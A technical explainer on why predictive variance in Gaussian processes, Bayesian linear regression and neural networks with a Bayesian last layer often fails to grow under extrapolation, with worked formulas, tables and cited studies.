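# Predictive Variance and Extrapolation in Neural Network Regression

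## What do interpolation and extrapolation mean for a regression model?

Regression predicts a number from other measurements, such as a boat's drag from its shape and speed or a power plant's output from the weather. A regression model fits a function to training examples. For each new input, many models output a predictive mean, which is the best guess, and a predictive variance, which expresses how far that guess is likely to be from the truth. Interpolation means predicting among the training examples, and extrapolation means predicting beyond them. Errors tend to grow under extrapolation, and the variance should grow with them, but in neural networks it often does not.

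Predictive variance can help a controller limit its reliance on a model that is extrapolating. *Learning dynamics for improving control of overactuated flying systems* (2020) used a Gaussian process (a probability distribution over functions) to predict corrections to the forces and torques that the flight controller commanded. The training data came from smooth pitching flights. The experimenters then commanded a sudden 40-degree roll from hover, far from anything in those data, and the predicted standard deviation (the square root of the variance) along one axis rose from 0.27 to 0.5. A rule in the controller faded out the learned correction as the uncertainty rose, and the vehicle stayed stable. When they repeated the roll without the rule, the vehicle became unstable. They picked the rule's thresholds by hand, so the result shows only that the approach worked on one vehicle with one setting.

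Many controllers now use learned models. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (Scampicchio, Arcari and colleagues, 2025) reviews a method in which the controller plans over a short horizon, applies only the first step, and then plans again. The main model comes from physics, and the learned part covers what the physics misses, such as a robot arm's contact with its surroundings or a wrong value for a moment of inertia. The constraints require the plan to keep the machine within its limits with a chosen probability, so a larger predictive variance forces a wider safety margin. If the variance stays small far from the data, the safety margin will be narrow where the model is least accurate.

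AI systems that act on a learned rating have the same problem. Suppose a network predicts how highly people would rate a situation, and a program searches for the situations with the highest predicted ratings. The search will favour inputs where the prediction is too high, and many of those are far from anything people have rated. If the error bars widened in those regions, they could be used to limit the search or to choose which situations people should rate next.

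A regression model's predictions and its uncertainty estimates can both fail when it extrapolates. In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026) fitted a range of models to measurements of yacht hulls to predict residuary resistance (the drag that remains after subtracting friction). They trained the models only on Froude numbers (speed divided by the square root of gravity times length) up to 0.35 and tested them on the 88 measurements above that, where resistance climbs steeply. The median error across eleven methods was 70 times as large as at the training speeds. The 95% intervals from every tree-based method contained none of the true values. Those from a Gaussian process, rescaled on data held back from training, contained 32%, compared with at least 94.7% at the training speeds.

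### The variance and how to score it

The predictive variance is the sum of the noise variance and the model variance. Noise variance, written σ_e², is scatter in the targets that more data would not remove. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives the example of measuring a table many times with a ruler and getting different readings because of measurement error. Model variance is uncertainty about the fitted function, which more data would reduce. Much of the literature calls the two parts aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. For the yachts, the model variance should grow above a Froude number of 0.35, but the noise in the towing tank need not change.

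Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, point out that the split between noise and learnable differences depends on the choice of model and features and is not a property of the data. If the yacht model's inputs omit the hull's shape, differences between hulls become noise that no number of further speed runs will remove, but a model given the shape can learn them.

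A model variance requires a distribution over possible functions, and Bayesian methods supply one. The modeller starts with a prior, which expresses how plausible different functions (or network weights) are before any data arrive. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data to give an updated distribution, the posterior. The model variance at an input is the spread of the posterior's predictions there. Modellers usually choose the prior's own settings by maximising the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the training targets averaged over everything the prior allows. This calculation uses only training data, so it doesn't need held-out data, the labelled examples kept out of training to tune or check the model.

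One way to check a model's predicted uncertainty is to measure coverage, the share of true values that fall inside its predicted intervals. For a Gaussian prediction, the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations to each side of the mean. A model is calibrated when its coverage matches the stated level, so that its 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. Coverage alone is not a sufficient check, because an infinitely wide interval always contains the true value.

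The log predictive density, or LPD, rewards accuracy and sharpness together. It is the average, over the test points, of the log probability density that the model gave to the true target. For a Gaussian prediction with mean μ and standard deviation σ, a true target t scores

log p(t) = −½ log(2π) − log σ − (t − μ)² / (2σ²)

and higher is better. Take an error of 1. With a predicted standard deviation of 0.1 the last term alone contributes −50, the narrow width earns back about 2.3, and the score comes to about −48.6. With a standard deviation of 1 the same error scores about −1.4. With a standard deviation of 10 it scores about −3.2, so excessive vagueness costs something too, but only logarithmically, whereas the penalty for overconfidence grows with the square of the error measured in standard deviations.

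Averaging over a test set doesn't dilute this penalty much. Suppose a model predicts with σ = 0.1 everywhere and is usually off by about 0.1, so its σ matches its typical error. Each such prediction has a log density about 1.8 higher than the same prediction made with σ = 1. It takes about 26 of them to offset a single miss of size 1. Even a modest number of extrapolation points can therefore almost entirely determine a test set's LPD.

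### The convex hull

The older meaning of interpolation and extrapolation was about time. In the 1940s, Kolmogorov and Wiener used extrapolation to mean predicting the future of a random process from its past, and interpolation to mean filling in values between observations. Machine learning researchers adopted the terms without defining them precisely. In an appendix, *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) reports finding no existing definition in the machine learning literature and gives one based on the convex hull.

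The convex hull of a set of training points x₁, …, x_N is the set of all their weighted averages, Σ νᵢxᵢ, with non-negative weights νᵢ that sum to one. In two dimensions, it is the shape enclosed by a rubber band stretched around the points. Predicting at a new point is interpolation if the point lies inside the hull or on its edge, and extrapolation if it lies outside.

With a single input, the hull is the range from the smallest training value to the largest. With two or more inputs, a point can lie outside the hull even if each of its inputs is within its training range. For example, the training data might cover a light boat at low speed, a light boat at high speed and a heavy boat at low speed, coded as (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). A heavy boat at high speed, (1, 1), has a weight and a speed that both occur in the data, but it is outside the hull because its coordinates add up to 2, while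 those of any weighted average of the training points add up to at most 1. Predicting for this boat is extrapolation, which makes sense because the data don't show how weight and speed combine.

### Input space or feature space

The earlier layers of a neural network turn each input into features, the outputs of the last hidden layer, and the final layer combines these features linearly. We can therefore draw the convex hull of the training data in either input space or feature space, and the same point can lie inside one hull and outside the other.

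For example, suppose a model has one input x, two features x and x², and training inputs −1, 0 and 1. In feature space the training points are (−1, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and their convex hull is the triangle with those corners. In that triangle, the second coordinate is always at least as large as the absolute value of the first. The input 0.5 lies between two training inputs, but its features, (0.5, 0.25), are outside the triangle. The same is true of every input between −1 and 1 that is not a training input, because x² is then smaller than |x|.

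Fiedler and Lucia (2023), in *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer*, found this in a small trained network with one input, two features and three training samples. The three samples lay on a straight line in feature space, but the features of the inputs between them curved away from it, so only the training samples counted as interpolation. They consider this classification correct. Nonlinear features can vary arbitrarily between two data points, so lying between them in input space guarantees little about an input's features.

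A linear final layer gives another reason to prefer feature space. If a new input's features are a weighted average of training features, the network's output is the same weighted average of its outputs at the training points, so it stays within the range of those outputs. An input inside the convex hull of the training inputs can still produce an output outside that range. The boundary in feature space is also the relevant one for the variance, because a model with a distribution over its last-layer weights computes the model variance from the features alone.

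### Nearly every new point is outside

Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) used the hull definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* and found that, above about 100 dimensions, a new sample almost never falls inside the convex hull of the training data.

The theory starts from a 1988 theorem of Bárány and Füredi about N points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball. As Balestriero and colleagues state it, the probability that a new point lies in their convex hull tends, as d grows, to 0 when N is below 2^(d/2)/d and to 1 when N is above it. This threshold is roughly 1,100 points for d = 30, 670,000 for d = 50 and 11 trillion for d = 100.

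The claim about 1 cannot be right for a single new point, as it happens, and correcting it makes their case stronger. Take any point y in the hull of N points from a ball of radius 1. Since y is a weighted average of those points, at least one of them, x, satisfies y·x ≥ y·y. That inequality places y inside the smaller ball whose diameter runs from the centre to x. The smaller ball has at most half the radius and therefore at most 1/2^d of the volume, so N of them together cover at most N/2^d of the original. The hull takes up next to none of the ball until N gets near 2^d, which is about a billion points for d = 30 and about 10³⁰ for d = 100. (The threshold of 2^(d/2) belongs to a different event, in which every one of the N points is a corner of the hull.)

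Real data are not spread evenly through a ball. Photographs, for example, have thousands of pixels but may vary in only a few ways. Such structure does not necessarily make interpolation more likely. Balestriero and colleagues tested this with simulated data on a curve winding through a space of d dimensions, where one number is enough to give a point's position on the curve. The number of samples needed to keep new points inside the hull still grew exponentially with d. When the data were confined to a flat four-dimensional subspace, raising d made no difference. The number of samples needed therefore depends on the dimension of the smallest flat subspace that contains all the data, which can be large even when the data lie on a simple curve.

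They then measured three image collections, with 50,000 training images for the handwritten digits of MNIST and for the small photographs of CIFAR, and a million for ImageNet. In pixel space the share of test images inside the hull fell towards zero well before they had used all the pixels. To judge feature space they took the 512 features of a pretrained image network, ResNet-18, and kept a random 10, 20 or 30 of them:

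| Share of test images inside the training hull | 10 features | 20 features | 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

The MNIST figures varied with the choice of features (by 17 points at 20 features), but the direction is the same in every row, and 30 features is a small fraction of 512. The test images come from the same collections as the training images, with no deliberate shift between them. *REx* had made the general point a year earlier that most of a shape's volume lies near its boundary in high dimension, so ordinary generalisation already requires extrapolation in the hull sense.

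Balestriero and colleagues concluded that extrapolation need not be avoided and that hull membership doesn't indicate how well a model will perform, because image classifiers achieve superhuman scores on images that almost all lie outside the convex hull of their training data. They called for a better geometric definition of interpolation and extrapolation.

### Replies

The replies mostly accept the counting but dispute the conclusions drawn from it. *Over-parameterization* (2022) agrees that the test images in image classification fall outside the training hull, even in a feature space of only 64 dimensions, but describes the extent of the extrapolation as "significant yet limited". Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, which limits how far a new image can be from the hull. A yacht's speed has no such fixed range, so a regression input could be at twice the tested speed.

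Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, goes further and denies that the networks extrapolate. The argument uses the same geometry as the three-sample example above but reaches the opposite conclusion. Two artificial neurons that respond to one input with bell-shaped curves trace out an arc in the plane of their activities. An input between two training inputs lands on the arc but off the straight line joining the two training points, so it falls outside their hull. Bonnasse-Gahot therefore argues that the hull should be defined in the low-dimensional space underlying the activities, not in the space of activities.

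To find that space, Bonnasse-Gahot trained small classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with 128 units in its last hidden layer, and then trained an autoencoder on the activities of those units. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and reconstructs the input from them. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the classifier's accuracy. Nearly all the test images lay inside the training hull in a compressed space of that size, and about half did when 16 numbers were used.

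This is decent evidence that a trained network's features vary in only a few ways. It is weaker evidence about interpolation, because a curved change of coordinates can change which points lie inside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues had already applied eight standard methods for drawing high-dimensional data in two dimensions to the corners of high-dimensional cubes. Each corner lies outside the hull of all the others, but the drawings made the data look like interpolation. An autoencoder that preserves accuracy is a more careful method than those eight, but the classifier's final layer is linear in the 128 activities, not in the autoencoder's four or eight numbers. The feature space of Fiedler and Lucia is therefore the relevant one for the variance that a linear final layer produces, even if a few numbers could describe the points in it.

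Bonnasse-Gahot's other experiment is harder to dismiss. It used the 16-number space, where about half the test images fall inside the hull. A statistical model predicted whether the classifier would get each image right, based on whether the image was inside the hull and how far it was from the nearest training image. Distance was the stronger predictor. An image inside the hull but far from any training image was more likely to be misclassified, while an image just outside the hull but close to a training image was likely to be classified correctly. For the weakest classifiers, fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, some of the distance measures did not show this pattern. The experiments are about classification, and regression errors also vary in size, but distance matters in regression for the same reason. A hull can include a large region with no training data, such as the middle of a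 ring of training points.

In a layer with hundreds of features, the yes-or-no label marks nearly every input as extrapolation, including ordinary ones that a network handles well. It also counts some points far from any data as interpolation, and it doesn't distinguish a yacht just above a Froude number of 0.35 from one far above it. Fiedler and Lucia keep the convex hull as the definition and object only that it is binary, since a prediction close to the hull may still be trustworthy. They propose a cost that rises smoothly as a point's features become harder to rebuild from the training features.

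## How do Gaussian processes and Bayesian linear regression behave far from the data?

Gaussian processes and Bayesian linear regression both have exact formulas for the model variance, so we can calculate how it behaves far from the training data. With the most common kernels, the variance of a Gaussian process grows as the input moves away from the data. In Bayesian linear regression, the variance can grow, level off or shrink to almost nothing, depending on the features. The final layer of a neural network is a linear regression on features, so its variance can do any of these things too.

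### The two formulas

Bayesian linear regression assumes that each target equals φ(x)ᵀw plus noise, where φ(x) is a list of features of the input and w is a list of weights, one per feature. The prior gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ_w², and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ_e². Let Φ be the matrix whose rows are the features of the training inputs, and let I be the identity matrix. Bayes' rule gives a Gaussian posterior over the weights, and the model variance at a new input is

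v(x) = φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ/σ_e² + I/σ_w²)⁻¹ φ(x)

The sum in brackets measures how tightly the data and the prior together constrain the weights. Each new training example adds to it, so more data cannot raise the variance. The predictive variance is v(x) + σ_e².

Fiedler and Lucia define α as the ratio of the two variances, α = σ_w²/σ_e², which turns the formula into

v(x) = σ_e² φ(x)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ + I/α)⁻¹ φ(x)

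They interpret α as a signal-to-noise ratio. It compares how much the weights could vary before any data arrived with how much the targets scatter. (In their version the I/α term skips the weight on the constant feature, which they expect to make little difference in practice.)

A Gaussian process puts a distribution directly on functions, with no need for weights. The function's values at any finite set of inputs have a joint Gaussian distribution, and the kernel k(x, x′) gives their covariances. After some noisy observations, the model variance is

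v(x) = k(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + σ_e² I)⁻¹ k_x

where K holds the kernel values between pairs of training inputs and k_x holds those between the new input and each training input. The variance at x before any data is k(x, x), and the term after the minus sign is the part that the data remove.

The usual example of a kernel is the squared exponential, k(x, x′) = s² exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)). The signal variance s² is the prior variance at every input, and the length-scale ℓ is roughly how far the input must move before the function can change much.

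Bayesian linear regression is a Gaussian process with kernel σ_w² φ(x)ᵀφ(x′). Rasmussen and Williams prove in *Regression*, a chapter of their 2006 textbook on Gaussian processes, that the two variance formulas agree exactly under this kernel. The squared-exponential kernel corresponds to a linear regression with infinitely many features instead of a finite number, and this difference explains most of the behavior described below.

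### One observation

Take a prior variance of 1 (σ_w² or s²) and a noise variance of 0.01, so that α = 100 for the linear models. With a single observation at x = 0, the squared-exponential formula reduces to

v(x) = 1 − exp(−x²/ℓ²)/1.01

For linear regression with one feature and one observation at x₁, it reduces to

v(x) = φ(x)² / (1 + 100 φ(x₁)²)

The table gives the model variance for two Gaussian processes and three choices of feature. The bump is exp(−x²/2), which peaks at 0.

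| Model | Observation at | v at 0 | v at 1 | v at 3 | v at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, ℓ = 1 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.64 | 0.9999 | 1.0 |
| Gaussian process, ℓ = 10 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.020 | 0.095 | 0.64 |
| Linear, bump feature | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0036 | 0.000001 | about 0 |
| Linear, straight line φ(x) = x | 1 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.089 | 0.99 |
| Linear, φ(x) = tanh(x) | 1 | 0 | 0.0098 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

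At the observation, all five models have a variance of about 0.01, the same as the noise variance. At x = 3 their variances differ by a factor of nearly a million. The Gaussian process with length-scale 1 has the same variance there as it would with no data. The bump model predicts a function value of zero with almost no variance, although there is no data there. The straight-line model's variance grows with x². The tanh feature levels off at 1, so the tanh model's variance levels off near 0.017.

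The zeros in the bottom two rows come from the features. Every straight line through the origin and every multiple of tanh equals 0 at x = 0, so these models have no uncertainty there even without any observations.

### The targets do not enter

Neither variance formula contains the training targets, so observing 0.2 at some input would give the same variance as observing 200 there. In *Regression*, Rasmussen and Williams note that this is a property of the Gaussian distribution. The variance therefore reflects where the data were, and measures the model's error only if the prior suits the function.

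Suppose the true function is x², and we fit the straight-line model to the one observation at x = 1, where the target is 1. At x = 10 the model predicts 9.9 with a predictive standard deviation of 1, but the true value is 100, which is 90 standard deviations away. The formula correctly multiplies the slope's uncertainty, about 0.1, by x, but it has no term for the possibility that the function isn't a line.

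The targets affect the predictive variance indirectly when the modeller uses them to choose settings such as ℓ or σ_e². Rasmussen and Williams show that this effect can be large, using data they generated with a length-scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1. They fixed the length-scale at a wrong value and chose the remaining settings by maximizing the marginal likelihood. With a length-scale of 0.3, the fitted noise standard deviation was 0.00005, and the error bars widened quickly away from each point. With a length-scale of 3, it was 0.89, and most of the variation was modelled as noise. The marginal likelihood was clearly higher for the true settings than for either of these fits, so the targets can correct a bad choice when the training data are informative about it.

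### What the features do at large x

The pattern in the table holds for any number of features and any amount of data. Once the training set and α are fixed, the matrix (ΦᵀΦ + I/α)⁻¹ is fixed too, and φ(x) is the only part of the formula that changes as x moves away. Let u₁, u₂ and so on be the eigenvectors of ΦᵀΦ, which are perpendicular directions in feature space, and let μ₁, μ₂ and so on be the eigenvalues. Each μ_j is the sum of the squared components of the training features along u_j, so it measures how much the data cover that direction. Then

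v(x) = σ_e² Σ_j (u_jᵀφ(x))² / (μ_j + 1/α)

If the features shrink to zero at large x, so does the variance. If they approach fixed values, the variance approaches a fixed value. If they grow in proportion to x, the variance grows with x². Changing α changes the size of the variance but not whether it shrinks to zero, levels off or grows.

In this formula, α has almost no effect along a direction that the training features cover well, because μ_j is much larger than 1/α there. If the features do not cover a direction at all, μ_j is zero and the term becomes σ_w² (u_jᵀφ(x))², so the prior alone sets the variance along that direction.

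With only a few features, data in one place reduce the variance everywhere. If the straight-line model has 100 observations at x = 1 instead of one, its variance at x = 10 falls from 0.99 to 0.01. The lower variance is right if the function is a line through the origin, since repeated measurements at one point are enough to estimate its slope precisely, but badly wrong if the line is only an approximation. For the Gaussian process with length-scale 1, no number of observations at x = 1 would noticeably reduce the variance at x = 10.

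### The relevance vector machine

The relevance vector machine, a popular method from the early 2000s, has the same problem as the bump model. *Sparse Bayesian Learning and the Relevance Vector Machine* (Tipping, 2001) proposed it as a Bayesian linear regression with one basis function (feature) per training example, typically a bump centred on that example's input. Each weight has its own prior variance, and training chooses these variances by maximising the marginal likelihood. For most weights the best prior variance is zero, which forces the weight to zero and removes its basis function. The training inputs whose basis functions remain are called relevance vectors. The resulting model is fast and supplies error bars, but Tipping warned in a footnote that these need careful interpretation, because the basis functions are centred on the training points and so the prior over functions depends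 on the data.

Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela (2005), in *Healing the Relevance Vector Machine through Augmentation*, showed that the relevance vector machine is most uncertain near its relevance vectors and grows more certain as the input moves away from them. Far from every relevance vector, all the basis functions are close to zero, so the prediction goes to zero and the predictive variance falls to the noise variance alone. Removing basis functions makes this problem worse because it also removes the variance they contribute.

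Any linear regression with a finite number M of features has a degenerate kernel, meaning one with a finite number of non-zero eigenvalues. If we draw a random function from such a model one value at a time, with each draw taking account of the earlier ones, the first M values can vary freely, but they determine all the weights and therefore every later value. Training data have the same effect, apart from the noise, so once enough observations have determined the weights, no uncertainty remains for other inputs. The squared-exponential kernel is not degenerate, so a finite number of observations always leaves some uncertainty elsewhere.

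If the basis functions grow without limit, the variance must eventually grow too, but this may happen too slowly to solve the problem. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela tried log(1 + (x − x_j)²), where x_j is the centre, and found that the error bars still did not widen as the input left the data. This function grows slowly, and the data have already made the weights nearly certain. With one such function centred at 0, the settings used above and 100 observations at x = 1, the model variance is only 0.0044 at x = 10, less than half the noise variance, and 0.04 at x = 1,000.

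### Adding a basis function at the test point

Their repair, which they call RVM*, leaves training unchanged. For each new input, it adds one basis function centred on that input, whose weight has its own prior variance τ². The variance becomes

v*(x) = v(x) + e²/(1/τ² + s)

where e is the part of the new function's value at x that the existing functions cannot reproduce, and s measures how much the training data constrain the new weight. Far from the data, a bump centred on the new input is almost zero at every training input. Then s is close to 0, e is close to 1, and the added variance is close to τ². Near the data the existing functions can imitate the new one, so e is small and little changes.

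In the one-observation example with τ² = 1, the repair raises the bump model's variance from 0.000001 to 0.9996 at x = 3, but only from 0.0099 to 0.00995 at x = 0.

The repair also works for the logarithmic functions, which is surprising because the added function is zero at its centre, the new input, and so adds nothing there directly. But it is large at the training inputs, so it gives the model another way to fit the training targets. This loosens the constraints on the existing weights, which increases the variance at the new input.

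Putting a bump at every possible input, not only at the test point, gives a Gaussian process. Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela space the centres evenly along a line and let their number go to infinity, scaling the variance of each weight so that the total variance stays finite. The sum over bumps of width λ becomes an integral equal to a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale √2 λ. The prior variance is the same everywhere because every input has bumps around it.

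The same fix works for approximations that speed up Gaussian processes by replacing the full kernel with one built from a small number of points. *A Unifying View of Sparse Approximate Gaussian Process Regression* (Quiñonero-Candela and Rasmussen, 2005) compares two approximations that make identical mean predictions. The subset-of-regressors method is a finite linear model and is overconfident in the way described above. The deterministic training conditional method restores the prior variance k(x, x) at a new input x, so its predictive variance rises to k(x, x) as x moves away from the chosen points. This makes the method less mathematically consistent, because the covariance between two function values now depends on whether they belong to training or test inputs. Repairs for ReLU networks also add functions to restore lost variance.

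RVM* is also less practical than the original, because it needs the whole training set to make a prediction rather than only the relevance vectors. Its inventors therefore presented it more as a demonstration than as a working method. They tested it on Boston house prices, with 13 inputs and about 455 training examples, and on a dataset on the motion of an eight-link robot arm, with 8 inputs and 2,000 training examples. The table shows the squared error (lower is better) and the LPD (higher is better).

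| | Boston, squared error | Boston, LPD | Robot arm, squared error | Robot arm, LPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance vector machine | 0.138 | −0.469 | 0.0043 | 1.216 |
| RVM* | 0.135 | −0.408 | 0.0040 | 1.330 |
| Gaussian process | 0.092 | −0.219 | 0.0024 | 1.745 |

On the house prices, RVM* had a significantly better LPD than the relevance vector machine, but their squared errors did not differ significantly, so the gain came from the variance. On the robot arm, the extra function also improved the mean predictions. The Gaussian process beat RVM* by more than RVM* beat the relevance vector machine, partly because its mean predictions were better. The relevance vector machine kept only 27 basis functions on average for the house prices and 252 for the robot arm, and Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela conclude that it had become too sparse to fit the data well.

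These tests split each dataset by cross-validation and did not hold out a distant region, so they provide little evidence about extrapolation. They do suggest that the shrinking variance does some harm even on ordinary test points.

### Why the data cannot set the new scale

Rasmussen and Quiñonero-Candela reject choosing the repair's τ² by maximising the marginal likelihood, the method used for the other weights. Far from the data, the new function hardly affects the fit to the training targets, so maximising the marginal likelihood will typically set τ² to zero, which removes the function and brings back the small error bars.

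The one-observation example shows how arbitrary the result can be. A bump centred at x = 3 has a height of only 0.011 at the observation, x = 0. Adding it improves the marginal likelihood only if the squared target exceeds 1.01, the model's predictive variance at 0 before seeing any data. If the target was 1, the best τ² is zero. If it was 2, the best τ² is about 24,000, because a function centred at 3 must be enormous to make a difference at 0. Neither value gives any information about the function near x = 3.

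They instead set τ² to the variance of the training targets, assuming that the function may vary everywhere about as much as it does in the data. They accept that other choices could be reasonable as long as the new function keeps some variance. The modeller therefore has to assume a scale far from the data. In the formula with α, the modeller also has to assume a scale for any direction in feature space that the training features do not cover.

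### Reverting to the prior

The variance of a squared-exponential Gaussian process does not shrink far from the data, but its predictions there depend on the prior. The predicted mean returns to the prior mean, which modellers usually set to zero, and the standard deviation returns to its prior value, s. The error bars are therefore right only if the prior was. For example, a process that had learned its scale from slow yachts would predict resistances typical of slow yachts at high speeds, where the true resistance climbs steeply.

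Fitting the kernel's scale to the data can also make it too small. *Gaussian Processes for Inferring Parton Distributions* (2025) uses Gaussian processes to estimate how a proton's momentum is divided among the particles inside it. Where no data constrain the function, the kernel's scale alone sets the variance around the prior mean. When the prior mean already fitted the data well, the marginal likelihood favoured a scale of around 0.1, which held the function close to the prior mean. This is sensible where there are data, but elsewhere it makes the error bars narrow only because the prior mean fitted well in a different region.

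The length-scale determines how far an input must be from the data before its variance returns to near the prior value. In the one-observation example, the variance at x = 3 is 0.9999 with a length-scale of 1 and 0.095 with a length-scale of 10. *GPRidge* (2026), which uses Gaussian processes to find the lowest-energy path between two arrangements of atoms, describes two failures. If the length-scale is too short, the variance at a new point stays at its prior value, and the search treats near-duplicates of known arrangements as informative. If it is too long, the variance collapses, and the search heads for the wrong arrangement with confident but wrong forces. To avoid this, the paper uses a prior that stops the length-scale from drifting too far either way.

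The fitted length-scale can grow as data are added. Pramanick and Karvonen (2026), in *Lengthscale Estimation for the Gaussian Kernel and Deterministic Response Functions*, studied a squared-exponential kernel fitted to noise-free observations of a fixed function of one input. For functions with no frequencies above some limit, they proved that the fitted length-scale grows at least as fast as √(log n), where n is the number of observations. This holds wherever the observations lie in the input interval, and for both maximum likelihood and leave-one-out cross-validation, which scores each observation using a model fitted to the others. The lower bound grows slowly, rising by a factor of about 1.4 between 100 and 10,000 observations. A longer length-scale isn't wrong in itself for such smooth functions, but it extends the region in which the model is confident.

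Even with a fixed length-scale, the squared-exponential kernel lets observations reduce the variance at distant inputs. With ℓ = 1 and a noise-free observation at x = 1, the variance at x = 2 is 0.63. Adding observations at 0 and −1 lowers it to 0.52, even though they are further away. The functions that this kernel allows are so smooth that their values on any short interval determine them everywhere. With enough noise-free observations between −1 and 1, the variance would therefore approach zero at every input, however distant. Real data are noisy and finite, so the variance falls only part of the way, and any resulting confidence depends on the assumption of extreme smoothness.

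D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, describe the variance under a squared-exponential kernel as roughly a constant minus a term that resembles an estimate of the density of the training inputs. The variance is therefore low where the data are dense and high elsewhere, although they expect the resemblance to weaken as the number of inputs grows. Other kernels have no such relation to density. When they fitted periodic data, the error bars widened beyond the data with a squared-exponential kernel but not with a periodic one. The periodic kernel had about half the error on a withheld test set (0.014 against 0.029) and a higher marginal likelihood. Its low variance far from the data is correct if the function keeps repeating there and seriously wrong if it doesn't, and the training data can't show which is the case.

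Many standard kernels are stationary, meaning they depend only on the difference between two inputs. *Empirical Gaussian Processes* (2026) argues that stationary kernels are poorly suited to extrapolation and instead estimates the prior mean and covariance from past examples of the same kind of function. On atmospheric climate data, this method recovered the seasonal cycle and an upward trend, with 21% lower error than an expert-designed kernel. It replaces a modeller's guess about behaviour far from the data with evidence, but only where the past examples cover that behaviour.

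For neural networks, the architecture helps determine the prior. As its layers become infinitely wide, a Bayesian neural network becomes a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function. D'Angelo and Henning examined the kernel for ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. The prior variance of this kernel differs between inputs, and they found no sign that the kernel reflects distance. There is therefore no general reason to expect its variance to be higher away from the training data. They found similar patterns of uncertainty when they sampled finite-width networks.

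## Why can a neural network with a Bayesian last layer be confident while extrapolating?

A Bayesian last layer is a Bayesian linear regression on the features of a trained neural network, so the same variance formula applies. Training usually sets both the features and α, using data that carry no information about the function far from the training inputs. The network may give a distant input almost the same features as a familiar one, or may have lost the features that would have varied there. Even when the features change, the α that best fits the training data can be far too small for extrapolation.

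### Two steps

The usual method first trains the whole network, typically by minimising squared error plus a penalty on large weights. It then discards the trained final-layer weights, holds all the earlier weights fixed, and does Bayesian linear regression from the features to the targets. Many papers call the result a neural linear model.

The method is popular because it takes little computation, needing only one pass through the network for a prediction and its variance. Ober and Rasmussen (2019) note in *Benchmarking the Neural Linear Model for Regression* that the computation needed for the marginal likelihood grows in proportion to the number of training examples, whereas for an exact Gaussian process it grows with the cube of that number. The posterior over the last layer is also exact, unlike a posterior over the whole network.

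A Bayesian last layer holds the earlier layers fixed, which leaves out any uncertainty about them. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) argue in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features* that the method underestimates model variance for this reason. The variance can also collapse because of the features the network has learned.

### Distant inputs with familiar features

Suppose the last hidden layer has a single tanh unit, which outputs tanh(x). Training inputs of 2 and 3 give features of 0.964 and 0.995, and an input of 10 gives a feature of 1.000. The last layer receives only the feature, so it gives an input of 10 almost the same prediction and variance as an input of 3. With σ_e² = 0.01 and α = 100, the model variance is 0.0051 at 3 and 0.0052 at 10.

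The variance at 10 stays near 0.0052 however large α becomes, because the two training examples already determine the tanh unit's weight. In general, no setting of the final layer can give different variances to two inputs with the same features.

This can also happen without saturation. If all the training data for a model of yacht drag come from calm water, wave height is always zero, so the network's weights on wave height have no effect on any training prediction. The penalty on large weights shrinks them towards zero. A yacht in two-metre waves then has almost the same features as the same yacht in calm water, and therefore similarly narrow error bars.

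*Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested tanh networks that predict the energy of carbon crystals, measuring uncertainty by the spread of predictions across an ensemble of 100 models. When the crystals were squeezed or stretched beyond the training range, the spread rose a little and then levelled off or fell, although the error kept growing.

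To test whether saturation was responsible, Kurniawan and colleagues looked at the outputs of the last tanh layer for graphene, a single sheet of carbon atoms. Under extreme compression, where the spread was low, the outputs were at their limits of −1 and 1. Under milder compression, where the spread was high, they were more varied. But the outputs were also at their limits near the sheet's normal spacing, within the training data, so the researchers concluded that saturation alone does not explain the drop in spread.

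The last observation is compatible with the tanh example, in which the distant input resembles the training inputs because those also bring the units close to saturation. But the experiment doesn't confirm this mechanism, because the output distributions don't show whether the same units were at the same extremes in both cases. The spread of an ensemble is also a different quantity from the variance of a Bayesian last layer.

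### Features that vary only away from the data

Suppose that one ReLU unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero at every training input and is positive only in a gap between them. The training data do not constrain its final-layer weight, so the unit would usefully raise the predictive variance in the gap by σ_w² times the square of its output. But it has no effect on the training predictions, so the error part of the loss gives no gradient for its weights. The weight penalty shrinks them at every step, until the unit outputs almost nothing in the gap either. Without the penalty, a network has such units only if its random starting weights and the course of training happen to produce them.

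*Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks* (Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues, 2020) reports this pattern in networks trained on noisy points from the curve y = x³, with no data between −2 and 2. With a strong penalty, functions drawn from the prior over the last-layer weights hardly varied in the gap, and the error bars there were nearly as narrow as beside the data. Without a penalty, only a minority of random initializations gave wide error bars in the gap.

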